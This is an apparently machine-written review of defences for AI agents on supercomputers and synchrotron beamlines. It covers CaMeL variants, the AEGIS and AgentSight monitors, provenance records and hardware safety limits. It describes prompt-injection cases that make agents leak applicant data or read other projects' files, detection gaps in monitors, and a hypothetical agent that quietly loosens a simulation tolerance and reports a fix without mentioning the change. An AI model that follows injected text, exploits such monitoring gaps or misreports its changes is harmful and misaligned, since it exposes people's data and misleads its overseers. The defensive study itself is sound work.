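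CaMeL also has a gap when agents delegate to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this boundary laundering. They built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the coordinator put the database text into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

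The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but not the data, and the interpreter prevents the sender from putting any tool output into the instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues used an extended version of AgentDojo to measure attacks and AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, to measure task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) uses the original AgentDojo to compare an adapted version of CaMeL with SecureClaw, a defence that lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

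| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | None | 12.9% | Baseline |
| The same | CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points below the baseline |
| The same | Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points below the baseline |
| *SecureClaw* | Adapted CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97, against 59 for SecureClaw |

The averages in the first three rows hide large differences between models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL gave GPT-5.5 no measurable extra protection against these fixed attacks. The drop in performance from using CaMeL was also smaller for the two strongest models, at about 14 points with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without data policies, so the results provide little evidence about attacks like the changed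 file path.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of undefended agents, but these later tests don't support that. CaMeL performs worse partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. It can prepare several branches, but it can't add a new step after reading an unexpected error, which debugging often requires.

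Other designs make different trade-offs. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a system called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security with no loss of completed tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces limits on what agents may delegate, which lowers performance by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface. The adapted system uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and an attack that altered the pixels on the screen still got past its strongest checks.

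CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every sequence of steps the program could take, and uses a model checker to test each path against rules in temporal logic. For example, the rule

A[ ¬submit U approve ]

requires that on every path (A) the program submits nothing until (U) it has obtained approval. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and revises the program, before the agent has called any tools. The check treats loops cautiously, so it can reject some safe programs.

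### A policy for debugging one failed job

A centre could combine these controls in a policy like this one:

```
Task       Find out why job 48213 in project A failed, and test a fix
Tools      read_file, write_file, job_status, submit_test
Read       /projects/A/run17, the log of job 48213, installed software
Write      /projects/A/run17/debug, a new folder
Jobs       At most 2, each on 1 node for 30 minutes, charged to project A
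Job code   Runs in a container with the same folders and no network
Network    Connection to the model provider only
Expiry     After 8 hours
Otherwise  Refuse, and report the request to the scientist
```

The agent runs in a container that has no SSH keys or Globus tokens and can't run sbatch. A small service outside the container has the scientist's access to Slurm and enforces the limits on jobs.

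The poisoned log contains an instruction to read a file in project B. The agent's container doesn't include project B's folder, so the agent can't open the file. Submitting a job to read it fails too, because the job runs in a container with the same folders. The policy stops the read unless the agent finds a flaw in the container or the service.

The agent reads an instruction in the log to keep resubmitting the job until it works. The service accepts two jobs and refuses the third, so the project loses at most 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 node-hour. The service has to count each job before passing it to Slurm, because otherwise it might accept fifty simultaneous requests against the same unused budget. It should also count a job if Slurm's confirmation gets lost. ASCEND doesn't yet detect duplicates in that case.

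A simulation repeats a calculation until the error falls below 10⁻⁸, and a job fails because the error never gets that low. An agent copies the input file to a debug folder, changes the limit to 10⁻⁴ and submits a test. The test finishes, and the agent reports that it has found a fix without mentioning the new limit. The agent's access policy allows the change because the agent used a permitted tool, wrote to a permitted folder and stayed within its budget.

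A stricter policy could forbid changes to this parameter, but then the agent couldn't correct it if a typo had caused the failure. Whether 10⁻⁴ is accurate enough depends on the science. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping the criteria for a correct result where the agent can't edit them, but this helps only if the criteria are right. Their checking program at first accepted a run that had silently switched to lower numerical precision, because it had relaxed its tolerance to match.

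### When the scope is unknown

This policy suits a narrow task, but much research is exploratory, and scientists can't list the files they will need before they know what they are looking for. Even the debugging policy could be too tight, since a 30-minute test won't reproduce a fault that appears after six hours. Peters-Gill and colleagues faced a similar problem in their experiments and left out data policies, partly because any selection would have been arbitrary.

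One option is to start with narrow permissions and widen them on request, as Purdue's Globus server does when it asks for consent to use another collection. In the debugging task, the agent might ask to read a library in project B, and the scientist could allow access to that one folder until the task ends. But injected text can also lead the agent to make a plausible request, and a scientist who receives dozens of requests may stop reading them. During an overnight run, nobody is there to answer. For such runs, the Kempner Institute points users to a Claude Code mode that denies any action requiring approval, so the agent may make little progress once it needs a permission nobody anticipated.

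Templates reduce the number of requests. Even exploratory projects contain many familiar steps, such as moving a dataset or running one simulation with a range of settings. A centre could write a policy template for each step, and the scientist would fill in the project and the budget. Charles University's job templates already work somewhat like this. Templates are less useful for a new kind of analysis, and a centre that wants to avoid complaints may make them too broad.

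A language model can also draft the policy. In CaMeLoT, a model turns the user's prompt into requirements from a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code rejects any that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. If the model drafts the policy before the agent reads any outside material, text in that material can't influence the draft. The model may still misunderstand the task. Scientists will notice if a draft is too narrow, because it blocks their work, but they may never notice if it is too broad. Drafts should therefore start narrow, and the scientist should review any change that widens them.

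The objection is strongest against policies that list exact files. Scientists who can't predict which files they will need usually still know which data must stay private and how much computing time they can use. An exploratory agent could read several projects if its model ran on the centre's own machines and it could not send data out. A separate agent could have internet access but work only with public data.

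## Can a facility see when an agent has left its task?

An exploratory agent needs fairly broad permissions, so a centre has to rely partly on watching how the agent uses them. Supercomputer centres already keep detailed logs. An investigator can usually tell from these logs which account opened a file or submitted a job, but not why.

### What ordinary logs contain

Suppose again that a scientist asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in project A, and the agent opens a file in project B. The table adapts Li's comparison of existing controls to this case.

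| Record | What it would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Login records | The scientist's identity and the time of login | Whether a later action came from the scientist's request |
| File audit | The account, the path and the time | Whether the task needed the file |
| Scheduler accounting | Any jobs, their cost and the project that paid | Whether the scientist or injected text prompted the job |
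| Network logs | The destination and the amount of data | The contents of encrypted requests to the model's provider |
| The agent's action log | Each tool call | Whether the call followed from the request or from text in the job's log |

Li concludes that a centre can't tell afterwards why an agent took an action unless the agent or its harness recorded the task and linked it to the actions that followed.

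The logs also record the same event at different levels. A harness may log a successful call to run a script, while the operating system logs a shell process writing to a file, and nothing connects the two entries. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that connects them. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the operating system's core. The tool captures the text that passes between the agent and its model, after the agent's machine has decrypted it, and separately captures what the agent's processes do. It then matches the two by each process's ancestry, timing (an action within half a second of a model's response) and shared text, such as a filename that appears in both.

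In one test, a README led an agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The monitoring tool AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model judged that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. The test staged only one attack, so it demonstrates the method but does not measure a detection rate. Monitoring slowed three ordinary programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

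Even when the text matches the action perfectly, an investigator learns only what the model read and wrote beforehand. A model's explanation of its own reasoning is unreliable evidence, as Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *K-Dense BYOK*, a paper about their company's research assistant.

### Tracing a result back to its prompt

Provenance is a record of which data, code, settings, prompts and actions produced a result. Scientific workflow software captured it long before agents came into use. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) explains that conventional records can show that one task's output fed another, but not why the workflow took that path. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) similarly notes that people rarely record their reasons for choosing a setting in a structured form. In an ordinary workflow, someone can read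 the script to see why one step follows another. An agent decides the next step during the run, so the record has to include that decision.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for this. It extends PROV, a web standard that describes the history of data in terms of entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). PROV-AGENT adds AI agents, their tool and model calls, and the prompts and responses. Standard links such as "used" and "was generated by" join these into one graph.

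Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, sensor readings go to a supercomputer, where a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings and another program scores them. An agent then uses GPT-4o, now an old model, to choose a setting. The record for layer 2 would include the following items.

| Item | Contents | Links |
|---|---|---|
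| Data | The predictions, their scores and the agent's decision for layer 1 | Used by the tool call, and traceable to the sensor readings |
| Tool call | The tool, its arguments and what it returned | Associated with the agent, and informed by the model call |
| Prompt | The text sent to the model | Used by the model call |
| Model | Its provider, name and settings | Used by the model call |
| Response | The text the model returned | Generated by the model call |
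| Output | The chosen setting | Generated by the tool call, and used again for layer 3 |

If layer 2 turns out badly, an engineer can follow the links back to the prompt and the sensor readings, and forward to the later layers that depended on the bad choice. Tracing forward matters because a print can have thousands of layers.

Flowcept, an open-source system from Oak Ridge, collects these records. A developer adds one line of code above each MCP tool and wraps the program that calls the model. Flowcept then captures the inputs and outputs and sends them to a database in the background.

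In the first evaluation of PROV-AGENT, Souza and colleagues ran five kinds of query on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They did not measure how often the records helped anyone find an error. Flowcept stored only an ID and a name for the agent. An investigator could identify the model, which had a separate record, but could not tell which version of the agent's code or tools had been running.

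### Flowcept in use

Rosendo, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*, describe a real experiment that used Flowcept. Over 40 days, an automated greenhouse at Oak Ridge photographed 360 pennycress plants exposed to nickel, and the Frontier supercomputer measured the plants from the images. Biologists asked an agent about the results in ordinary English. Flowcept recorded every agent decision, model call, piece of generated code and supercomputer job, which added less than 1% to the running time.

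All calls to language models went through one gateway, so developers didn't have to remember to wrap each call for it to be recorded. The system can also summarise a run as a provenance card. One card covers 24 tasks and lists the image-analysis model, the exact version of its code, the input file, the plants selected and the Frontier node that did the work. These details would be enough to check whether an agent had analysed the right plants.

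A scientist can ask the agent to check a written report against its card. Rosendo and colleagues warn that a model has blind spots when it reviews output from the same model, so a scientist still has to review the report. They also found that nobody can query the records while the provenance service is down, and argue that centres should run it as basic infrastructure. Their evaluation covers speed and cost but does not test whether the records would expose an agent that had left its task.

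Using a chat agent to read the records can introduce errors too. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, tested one that answers questions about Flowcept's records. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 scored highest on 20 test questions, between 0.91 and 0.97 out of 1, but GPT and Claude also judged the answers. During a live chemistry run on ethanol, a scientist asked how many atoms the original molecule had. The agent answered 81 instead of 9 because it also counted the atoms in all the fragments. It also gave the right number for a bond energy but the wrong unit, because the record didn't include one. These models are more than a year old, but an investigator should still look at the stored record before acting on a chat agent's summary of it.

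The value of a record as evidence about an agent's conduct also depends on which program writes it. Flowcept captures agent activity from inside the agent's own program. Brueckner and colleagues argue that a record an agent could have written is not evidence about that agent. In their assistant, a separate part of the application monitors each action and writes the log, and the agent has no tool for writing to it. The application also labels each link between a step and a file it read or changed as "observed" if the application detected it directly, "inferred" if a neighbouring step might have made the change, and "declared" if only the model reported it. Investigators could use such labels on a cluster, where several jobs often write to one folder.

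No one has tested a complete chain of this kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that follows evidence from an agent's sources to its final answer and any repairs. They also distinguish between information that influences an action and information that supports it. A false statement in an agent's memory may cause an action without justifying it, and a graph that shows only what influenced the action could make it look well founded.

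### Checking an agent while it runs

Provenance helps people who already suspect a problem. Behavioural attestation is meant to raise the suspicion, by continuously checking an agent's observed actions against a declared list of what its task allows. Li and colleagues built a system called AEGIS that does this on Slurm clusters, to catch agents that injected text has diverted. It works as follows:

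1. Before the agent starts, AEGIS loads a constraint profile, which is the declared list. It covers data access, network connections, tools, limits on running time and memory, and the flow of data between projects or agents. A user can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job.
2. On each node, a collector uses eBPF to watch six kinds of system call, which are requests that programs make to the operating system. The six are for opening a file, reading, writing, connecting to another machine, sending data and starting a program.
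3. Once a second, the collector sends a signed bundle of evidence to a central verifier. The bundle lists the files the agent accessed and how much data it moved.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile and rates any violation as minor, moderate, severe or critical.
5. The verifier also compares agents with each other, using a graph of file and network activity across the cluster. If one agent writes to a path and another soon reads from it, AEGIS raises an alert about a possible covert channel.
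6. AEGIS responds through Slurm. For a minor violation it slows the job down, and for a moderate one it removes access to shared storage. It suspends the job for a severe violation. For a critical one it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

The policy for debugging job 48213 could serve as a profile with few changes. If the agent opened a file in project B, the next bundle would include the file's path, and the verifier would find that the profile doesn't allow it. By then the agent would have opened the file. A container without project B's folder would have prevented this, so AEGIS is most useful where a centre can't set such a tight boundary in advance.

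Li and colleagues staged four attacks on a 256-core machine and ran each one three times. AEGIS detected all of them every time.

| Attack | Median delay | Median data sent before detection | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file in shared storage | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes | A forbidden path and an unapproved destination |
| Text left by another job on the same node | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes | A breach of the network rules |
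| Compromised tool | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes | A sensitive file and data leaving the cluster |
| Several agents working together | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes | Forbidden paths and the comparison across agents |

Li and colleagues also ran AEGIS and four rival methods on recorded traces of the attacks. File auditing, a strict sandbox and network software that looks for sensitive data each caught two of the four attacks. Software that analysed each agent separately caught none. The team built its own versions of the rival methods, so the comparison depends on how well these represent the products that centres use.

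AEGIS raised no alerts when tested on six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. The workflows included two agents with permission to share files and an agent that came close to its limit for sending data to a model.

### Four attacks and 42 harmless actions

These results show that the parts of AEGIS work together on real hardware. They are much weaker evidence about attacks that its developers did not design. The twelve successes come from four attacks run three times each, and the repeats test only whether detection is consistent.

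Li and colleagues also removed parts of AEGIS one at a time in a controlled simulation. Four specialised checks look for excessive data volumes, sensitive files, covert channels between agents and known injection phrases. When one of these checks was removed, AEGIS missed only the attack that check was meant for and caught the other three. With only a basic list of allowed paths, it caught none of the four attacks.

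They interpret this as evidence that the checks complement each other. But the developers would also get this result if they had chosen one check for each attack, and then a fifth kind of attack might match none of them. AEGIS leaves the check for injection phrases off by default, so in this simulation the default version would have caught three of the four attacks. The rules overlapped more on the real machine, where the compromised tool also opened a sensitive file. Attacks written by an outside team that hadn't seen the checks would be a much stronger test.

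The harmless workflows are a small sample too. Let p be the probability that AEGIS raises a false alarm on a harmless action. If the 42 actions were independent and chosen at random, the probability of no alerts would be

(1 − p)⁴²

A system with a false-alarm rate of about 6.9% would still have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in a test like this one, so 6.9% is a reasonable upper limit on the rate. At that rate, an agent that performed 200 harmless actions would set off about 14 alerts. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 randomly chosen harmless actions without an alert. The real uncertainty is larger, because Li and colleagues chose the actions and grouped them into only six workflows.

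Larger tests of similar systems did produce false alarms. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, tested another system-call monitor on two sets of harmless programming runs. It wrongly blocked something in 2.3% of runs in the set of 218 and 5.0% in the set of 1,372, counting only runs that it could trace fully. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. These rates are per run, and a run contains many actions, so they are not directly comparable with the 7%, but they suggest that a centre should expect some false alarms. A wrong "critical" verdict would end a scientist's computing job and revoke credentials, so a centre might begin by sending alerts to staff without any automatic response.

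Li and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the profile, because AEGIS treats everything a profile allows as compliant, even if the profile allows too much. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, show how hard it is to write precise rules. They collected the instructions for agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules that a computer could in principle check. Only 26.4% were complete as written, and the rest needed knowledge of the project or the current task. To enforce "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, a monitor must know which command runs the tests. A rule such as "use only this experiment's data" would present the same difficulty on a cluster, because someone has to list the folders.

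Even a precise profile describes files, programs and amounts of data, but little of the science. When the debugging agent loosened the simulation's error limit, for example, AEGIS would have observed only a permitted write to a permitted folder. If a provenance record included the old and new input files, a scientist who checked it could find the change later.

### Half a second of data

The delay of 500 ms mostly reflects how Li and colleagues timed the attacks. AEGIS sends a bundle every second, and they injected each attack halfway through that second. With a bundle every 100 ms the delay fell to about 50 ms, and with one every 10 seconds it rose to 5 seconds. A violation at a random moment would go undetected for about half an interval on average and a whole interval at worst. These times don't include the time Slurm then needs to suspend or end the job.

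The small amounts of data are also a result of the test. The attacks sent at most a few hundred bytes because their payloads were that small. In general, a program that sends data at r bits per second for t seconds sends

D = r × t / 8

bytes. On a connection that sustains 1 gigabit per second, which is an assumed rate, half a second is enough for 62.5 megabytes. At 10 gigabits per second it is enough for 625 megabytes. An agent that passes data through its model would send much less in that time, since each request can hold only what fits in the model's context window. But 62.5 megabytes is more than enough for a stolen access key or a table of unpublished results. Li and colleagues suggest that centres block forbidden actions directly for selected resources, where even a short delay is too long.

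Shorter intervals use more processor time. The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time with one bundle per second and 0.44% with ten. These figures are small, but they exclude the work the collector does each time a program makes one of the six system calls. In stress tests, programs that only opened files took 24.0% longer with the collector running, and programs that only read took 28.3% longer.

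Few real programs behave like that. If a program spends a fraction f of its time on reads, and each read takes 28.3% longer, the whole program takes about

f × 28.3%

longer. For a simulation that spends 2% of its time reading, the slowdown is about 0.6%. For an analysis that spends half its time reading thousands of small files, it is about 14%. Li and colleagues' own simulations gave slowdowns of 0.33% for jobs dominated by calculation and 3.87% for jobs dominated by file access. They describe these as trends and not as measurements from a working cluster. A centre should therefore measure the slowdown on its own jobs, especially those that use many small files.

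### Who may read the records?

A record detailed enough to explain an agent's actions can expose confidential work. Wang and colleagues note that these records may include credentials, private documents and whatever the agent's tools returned. Monitoring tools differ in how much they need to collect. AgentSight reads the decrypted conversation, so whoever runs it can read everything the scientist types to the agent. AEGIS mainly collects file paths, destinations and amounts of data, which is less intrusive, although a folder name alone can reveal an unpublished project.

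Outside companies may also see the records. The chat agent for Flowcept's records sends the model a description of the data instead of the raw records, partly to protect sensitive work. That description still includes a few example values for each field, so a centre with confidential data would need to remove them.

Rosendo and colleagues plan to turn Flowcept's records into training data for biology models. This could be valuable, but a biologist who agreed to record keeping for reproducibility may not want a model trained on their half-formed questions and failed analyses. Centres should ask separately for permission to use the records for other purposes.

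Storage limits how much anyone can keep. AEGIS produces 86,400 bundles a day for each agent. If a bundle averaged 2 kilobytes, an invented figure, AEGIS would produce about 86 gigabytes a day for 500 agents. Copying the scientific data too would be impractical, since the greenhouse campaign alone kept hundreds of terabytes of image masks and measurements. Flowcept typically stores a large file's location instead of a copy, which helps only while the file stays in place.

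Brueckner and colleagues' assistant also stores a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed. To save time, it records only the size and date of files larger than 512 megabytes. Many simulation outputs are larger than that, and a matching size and date don't prove that the contents are the same. The assistant also shortens tool arguments longer than 4 kilobytes, so the log may lack part of a long script that the agent passed to a tool.

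Different people need different parts of the record. A centre could give scientists the full history of their own agents, while security staff would normally see only system events and alerts. Staff could open the prompts only during an investigation, and the centre would log each time they did. The centre could also delete prompts sooner than the list of actions. Scientists should know all this before they start an agent, because the record may also contain their colleagues' data.

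Deleting part of a record can conflict with proving that the rest is genuine. AEGIS keeps its verdicts in a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record and H is the hash function. If someone alters or removes an old record, the later hashes no longer match. Wang and colleagues found that few agent systems report this protection. They also found that privacy makes it harder to provide, because a centre may have to delete the material that an auditor would want to check. They suggest protecting only the structure of the record, meaning which steps happened and in what order. A centre could then delete a sensitive prompt and still prove that nobody had removed or rearranged the steps, but an investigator could no longer read what the scientist had asked the agent to do.

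## What more is needed when the tool controls a physical instrument?

Monitoring software such as AEGIS reports a forbidden action up to a second after it happens. That may be soon enough for a file on a cluster. But a motor can push a sample into a detector in less time, so ending the job after the report may be too late to prevent damage.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, list several ways an instrument differs from a software service. An instrument keeps its state, so a command to move 5 mm left can be safe from one position and cause a collision from another. It serves one experiment at a time. An operation may take hours and use up an irreplaceable sample, and some operations can injure people. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, add that a sample can change while the instrument measures it. An agent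 therefore can't always go back and try something else, as it could with a simulation.

Much of the published work on instrument agents comes from synchrotrons, ring-shaped accelerators that produce intense X-rays for dozens of beamlines. Each beamline is a station with its own optics, sample stage and detectors. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent's possible mistakes at a beamline by their consequences. A wrong answer to a physics question does no harm in itself, and a faulty data conversion wastes computing time. Moving a motor to the wrong place can lose minutes or hours of beam time, and a motor driven past its limit may need repair.

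Mistakes with the accelerator itself affect all its users. At the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, any interruption of the beam typically stops dozens of experiments for at least 30 minutes (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*).

### How software moves a motor

Most of these facilities use the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS). In EPICS, each quantity that a program can read or set is called a process variable and has its own name on the network. One variable might hold a motor's position, and writing a new number to it moves the motor. Another might hold the state of a shutter. The Advanced Light Source has more than 230,000 process variables.

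Bluesky is a set of Python programs that usually works on top of EPICS. Its companion library, Ophyd, groups process variables into devices such as motors and detectors. Bluesky's RunEngine carries out plans, which are prepared measurement procedures. At many beamlines a Queue Server holds waiting plans and runs them one at a time.

Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) explain in *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* that a typical two-dimensional scan needs two motors, their start and end positions, the number of steps and the exposure time. Because of the radiation, nobody may be in the experiment room while the beam is on, so people already run the whole instrument through software, which an agent can use too.

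### Why a prompt is not a safety limit

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) bases its recommendations on agents in use at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), Argonne's synchrotron. Its authors treat an agent as a fallible operator that must never be responsible for safety. If a limit is set only in the prompt, the model may misread or misapply it, and nothing will stop the wrong command from reaching the motor.

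Tripathi and colleagues, also at the APS, measured the difference. They wrote 50 scenarios in which an agent should refuse to move a motor, and ran them with four models on a simulated EPICS controller. In one version the safety rules were only in a prompt of about 700 tokens. In the other, the tool server checked every command in code before sending it. The checks covered limit switches, the permitted range, the size of the move, the speed, and how long a motor may run continuously. For a motor at position x with a permitted range from a to b, a move to x′ had to satisfy

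a ≤ x′ ≤ b  and  |x′ − x| ≤ (b − a) / 2

With the prompt alone, 15 of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command, compared with none when the checks were in code. Nine of the 15 were single moves of more than half the motor's range, and only one came from a prompt injection.

The zero shows that the code works, but not that the rules are sufficient, because the checks enforce the same rules that the scenarios break. For example, two moves of 40% of the range in the same direction would each stay within the size limit. Every scenario also required a refusal, so the test can't show how often the checks block legitimate moves. The 15 failures are better evidence. They came from models available in May 2026, and newer ones may follow the prompt more closely, but a facility would have to test that again for each new model.

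### Limits, gateways and locks

Du and colleagues recommend putting limits in firmware (the software inside the device) or in EPICS and Bluesky where possible, and otherwise in the tool's code. Limits closer to the hardware cover more of the routes a command can take to reach it. For example, a check inside one tool doesn't stop a script that opens its own EPICS connection. The limits should cover travel, speed, acceleration, exposure and the rate of commands, as well as forbidden combinations of instrument states. Requests outside them should fail closed, so no command reaches the hardware.

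They also propose a dedicated EPICS gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway exposes only a named set of process variables, which are read-only by default. Staff then allow writing to the few that a workflow needs. The agent can't loosen this restriction by changing its own code, as long as its computer has no other connection to the control system. The gateway can also log the agent's traffic separately and limit its rate.

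A gateway can't check whether a series of permitted writes makes a sensible measurement, so Du and colleagues advise against giving agents raw motor commands for routine work. A tool called acquire_image could take a location and a step size, and ordinary code would then operate the motors, shutter and detector in the right order.

Even sensible commands can conflict if they come from two sources. Du and colleagues want each instrument to have one lock, shared by agents, graphical interfaces, notebooks and scripts, so that only the lock's holder can change anything. The lock should expire safely if the holder crashes, and a human operator must be able to revoke it and take over immediately.

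BAIT MCP, an APS tool server, prevents some conflicting commands through the Bluesky Queue Server. The RunEngine has a single slot for plans and device writes, so the Queue Server rejects an agent's request to move a motor during a scan. Reading a value uses a separate background task, so the agent can still check on the scan. But the Queue Server can't detect when someone moves the same motor through another EPICS program. BAIT MCP also offers a tool that sets a device directly and immediately. The tool has no approval step of its own, so unless the harness adds one, the agent's commands will move hardware without review.

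These recommendations are worth taking seriously because they come from people who run such systems daily. But Du and colleagues don't report how often each control has stopped a bad command, or compare beamlines with and without it.

### One image through every check

At the APS's 26-ID nanoprobe, a user showed an agent overview images of a patterned device and asked for a fine scan around the centre of an interface. The agent ran in EAA, a harness that Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed for beamlines. It fitted the line y = −2045 − 0.58x to the interface, placed the interface's centre at about x = 1000, y = −2624, and called the acquire_fine_scan tool once.

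Suppose the scan covers an area of width w and height h in steps of s, with an exposure of τ seconds per point. Ignoring the time the motors need, it takes

T = (w / s) × (h / s) × τ

Scanning a square 100 micrometres on each side, with 1-micrometre steps and 0.01 seconds per point, takes 100 seconds. With 0.1-micrometre steps, the scan takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, and the same area receives 100 times the exposure. A misplaced decimal point in the step size could therefore ruin a delicate sample even if every motor stays within its range.

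The table follows the request through a beamline that has all the recommended controls, with illustrative limits.

| Control | What it does with this request | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Logs the call and, if local policy requires it, asks the scientist to confirm | A scan the scientist doesn't want |
| Tool server | Checks that the agent may use this tool, and checks the area, step size and exposure | The three-hour scan, if the limit is ten minutes |
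| Instrument lock | Reserves the instrument for this scan | A scan while an operator is aligning the optics |
| EPICS gateway | Passes writes to the motors, shutter and detector that the scan uses | A write to any other device |
| Control software | Checks positions, speeds and the state of the instrument | A move that is unsafe with the detector in its present position |
| Firmware and interlocks | Stop a motor at its limit switch, and keep the shutter closed unless the room is secure | A dangerous movement or exposure that every earlier check missed |

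The tool then returns the image and releases the lock. If the harness loses contact partway through, it should check the scan's status on the instrument server before repeating the call, because the scan may still be running. For the same reason, it shouldn't report a cancellation until the server confirms that the scan has stopped.

The request could pass every check and still produce an image of the wrong place. In an EAA trial at another APS beamline, the control software and the scanning tool displayed the sample with opposite vertical directions. The agent handled this correctly, but if it had confused the two, it might have scanned the wrong part of the sample while staying well within the permitted range.

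### LAP, a protocol for instruments

Zhu and colleagues propose a common standard for this kind of work, the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP). Each instrument gets a program called an Instrument Agent, which translates requests into the device's own commands and need not contain a language model. To use an X-ray diffractometer, which measures crystal structure, a scientist's agent would proceed as follows:

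1. It reads the InstrumentCard, a signed description of what the instrument can do. The card lists each operation's physical limits and safety class, along with the instrument's calibration.
2. It requests an exclusive reservation for a fixed time and must keep renewing it, so a crashed agent can't block the instrument indefinitely. The Instrument Agent rejects late commands from an expired reservation.
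3. It submits a task with exact settings. If it starts from a phrase such as "fine-step powder pattern from 10 to 80 degrees", the Instrument Agent may propose settings, but nothing moves until the scientist's agent confirms them.
4. The Instrument Agent checks the settings against the limits and refuses the task if the calibration has expired.
5. It returns the measurement with units, an uncertainty and a record of the settings.

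What happens between steps 4 and 5 depends on the operation's safety class. S0 is an emergency stop, which bypasses the reservation. S1 covers routine, reversible operations, which need no further permission. S2 covers operations that are costly or hard to reverse, or that use up an irreplaceable sample. These need either fresh approval or a standing permission. S3 covers hazardous operations, such as those with lasers or high voltage, which need a signed approval from a responsible person and confirmation that the interlocks are in place.

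The approval contains a hash of the exact request:

h = SHA-256(instrument, operation, settings)

If the agent raises the laser power after receiving approval, h changes and the Instrument Agent rejects the request. Each approval also works only once. The label is the weak point because a laboratory could mark a dangerous operation as S1 and still sign the card validly. Zhu and colleagues suggest minimum classes for each type of instrument, but this would require a shared vocabulary that doesn't exist yet.

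LAP had no implementation, and so no test results, when it was published in June 2026. The planned next step was a simulated diffractometer on a laptop.

Zhu and colleagues' claim that MCP's tool descriptions can't express an instrument's properties seems too strong. MCP describes a tool's inputs in JSON Schema, which can state minimum and maximum values, and LAP's own cards use JSON Schema to do this. An MCP server could also offer a tool that reserves the instrument and returns an identifier, then refuse any command that lacks the identifier. Du and colleagues get most of the protection they want from control software underneath MCP.

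Within one facility, well-designed MCP tools could therefore do much the same job as LAP. LAP would be more useful to an agent that works with many laboratories, because "reserved" and "hazardous" would mean the same thing at all of them. Without shared definitions, each laboratory can define its own reservation tool, which every visiting agent has to learn.

### Trials on working instruments

The best-known accelerator system is Osprey, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, so that an operator can edit or reject individual steps (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). Analysis runs in read-only mode, and anything that writes to the control system needs human approval.

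In the Advanced Light Source trial, a physicist asked an Osprey-based assistant to vary the gaps of the insertion devices, which are adjustable rows of magnets that produce X-rays. The assistant had to find each device's recent range, move it through 30 positions and back, and measure the size of the beam. It found the right process variables, wrote the scripts and ran the experiment on the live machine. Preparation took a few minutes and the measurement about an hour. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several hours to prepare the experiment, but they didn't time one, and this is only one experiment.

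The APS uses Osprey more cautiously. Most of its work there is read-only, such as finding which beam monitors fail most often. Agents may write only to listed variables within set limits, and only for well-defined procedures. Osprey can't yet arbitrate between two agents that try to use the same part of the accelerator. Du and colleagues say this hasn't been a practical limitation so far, because so few operations involve writing.

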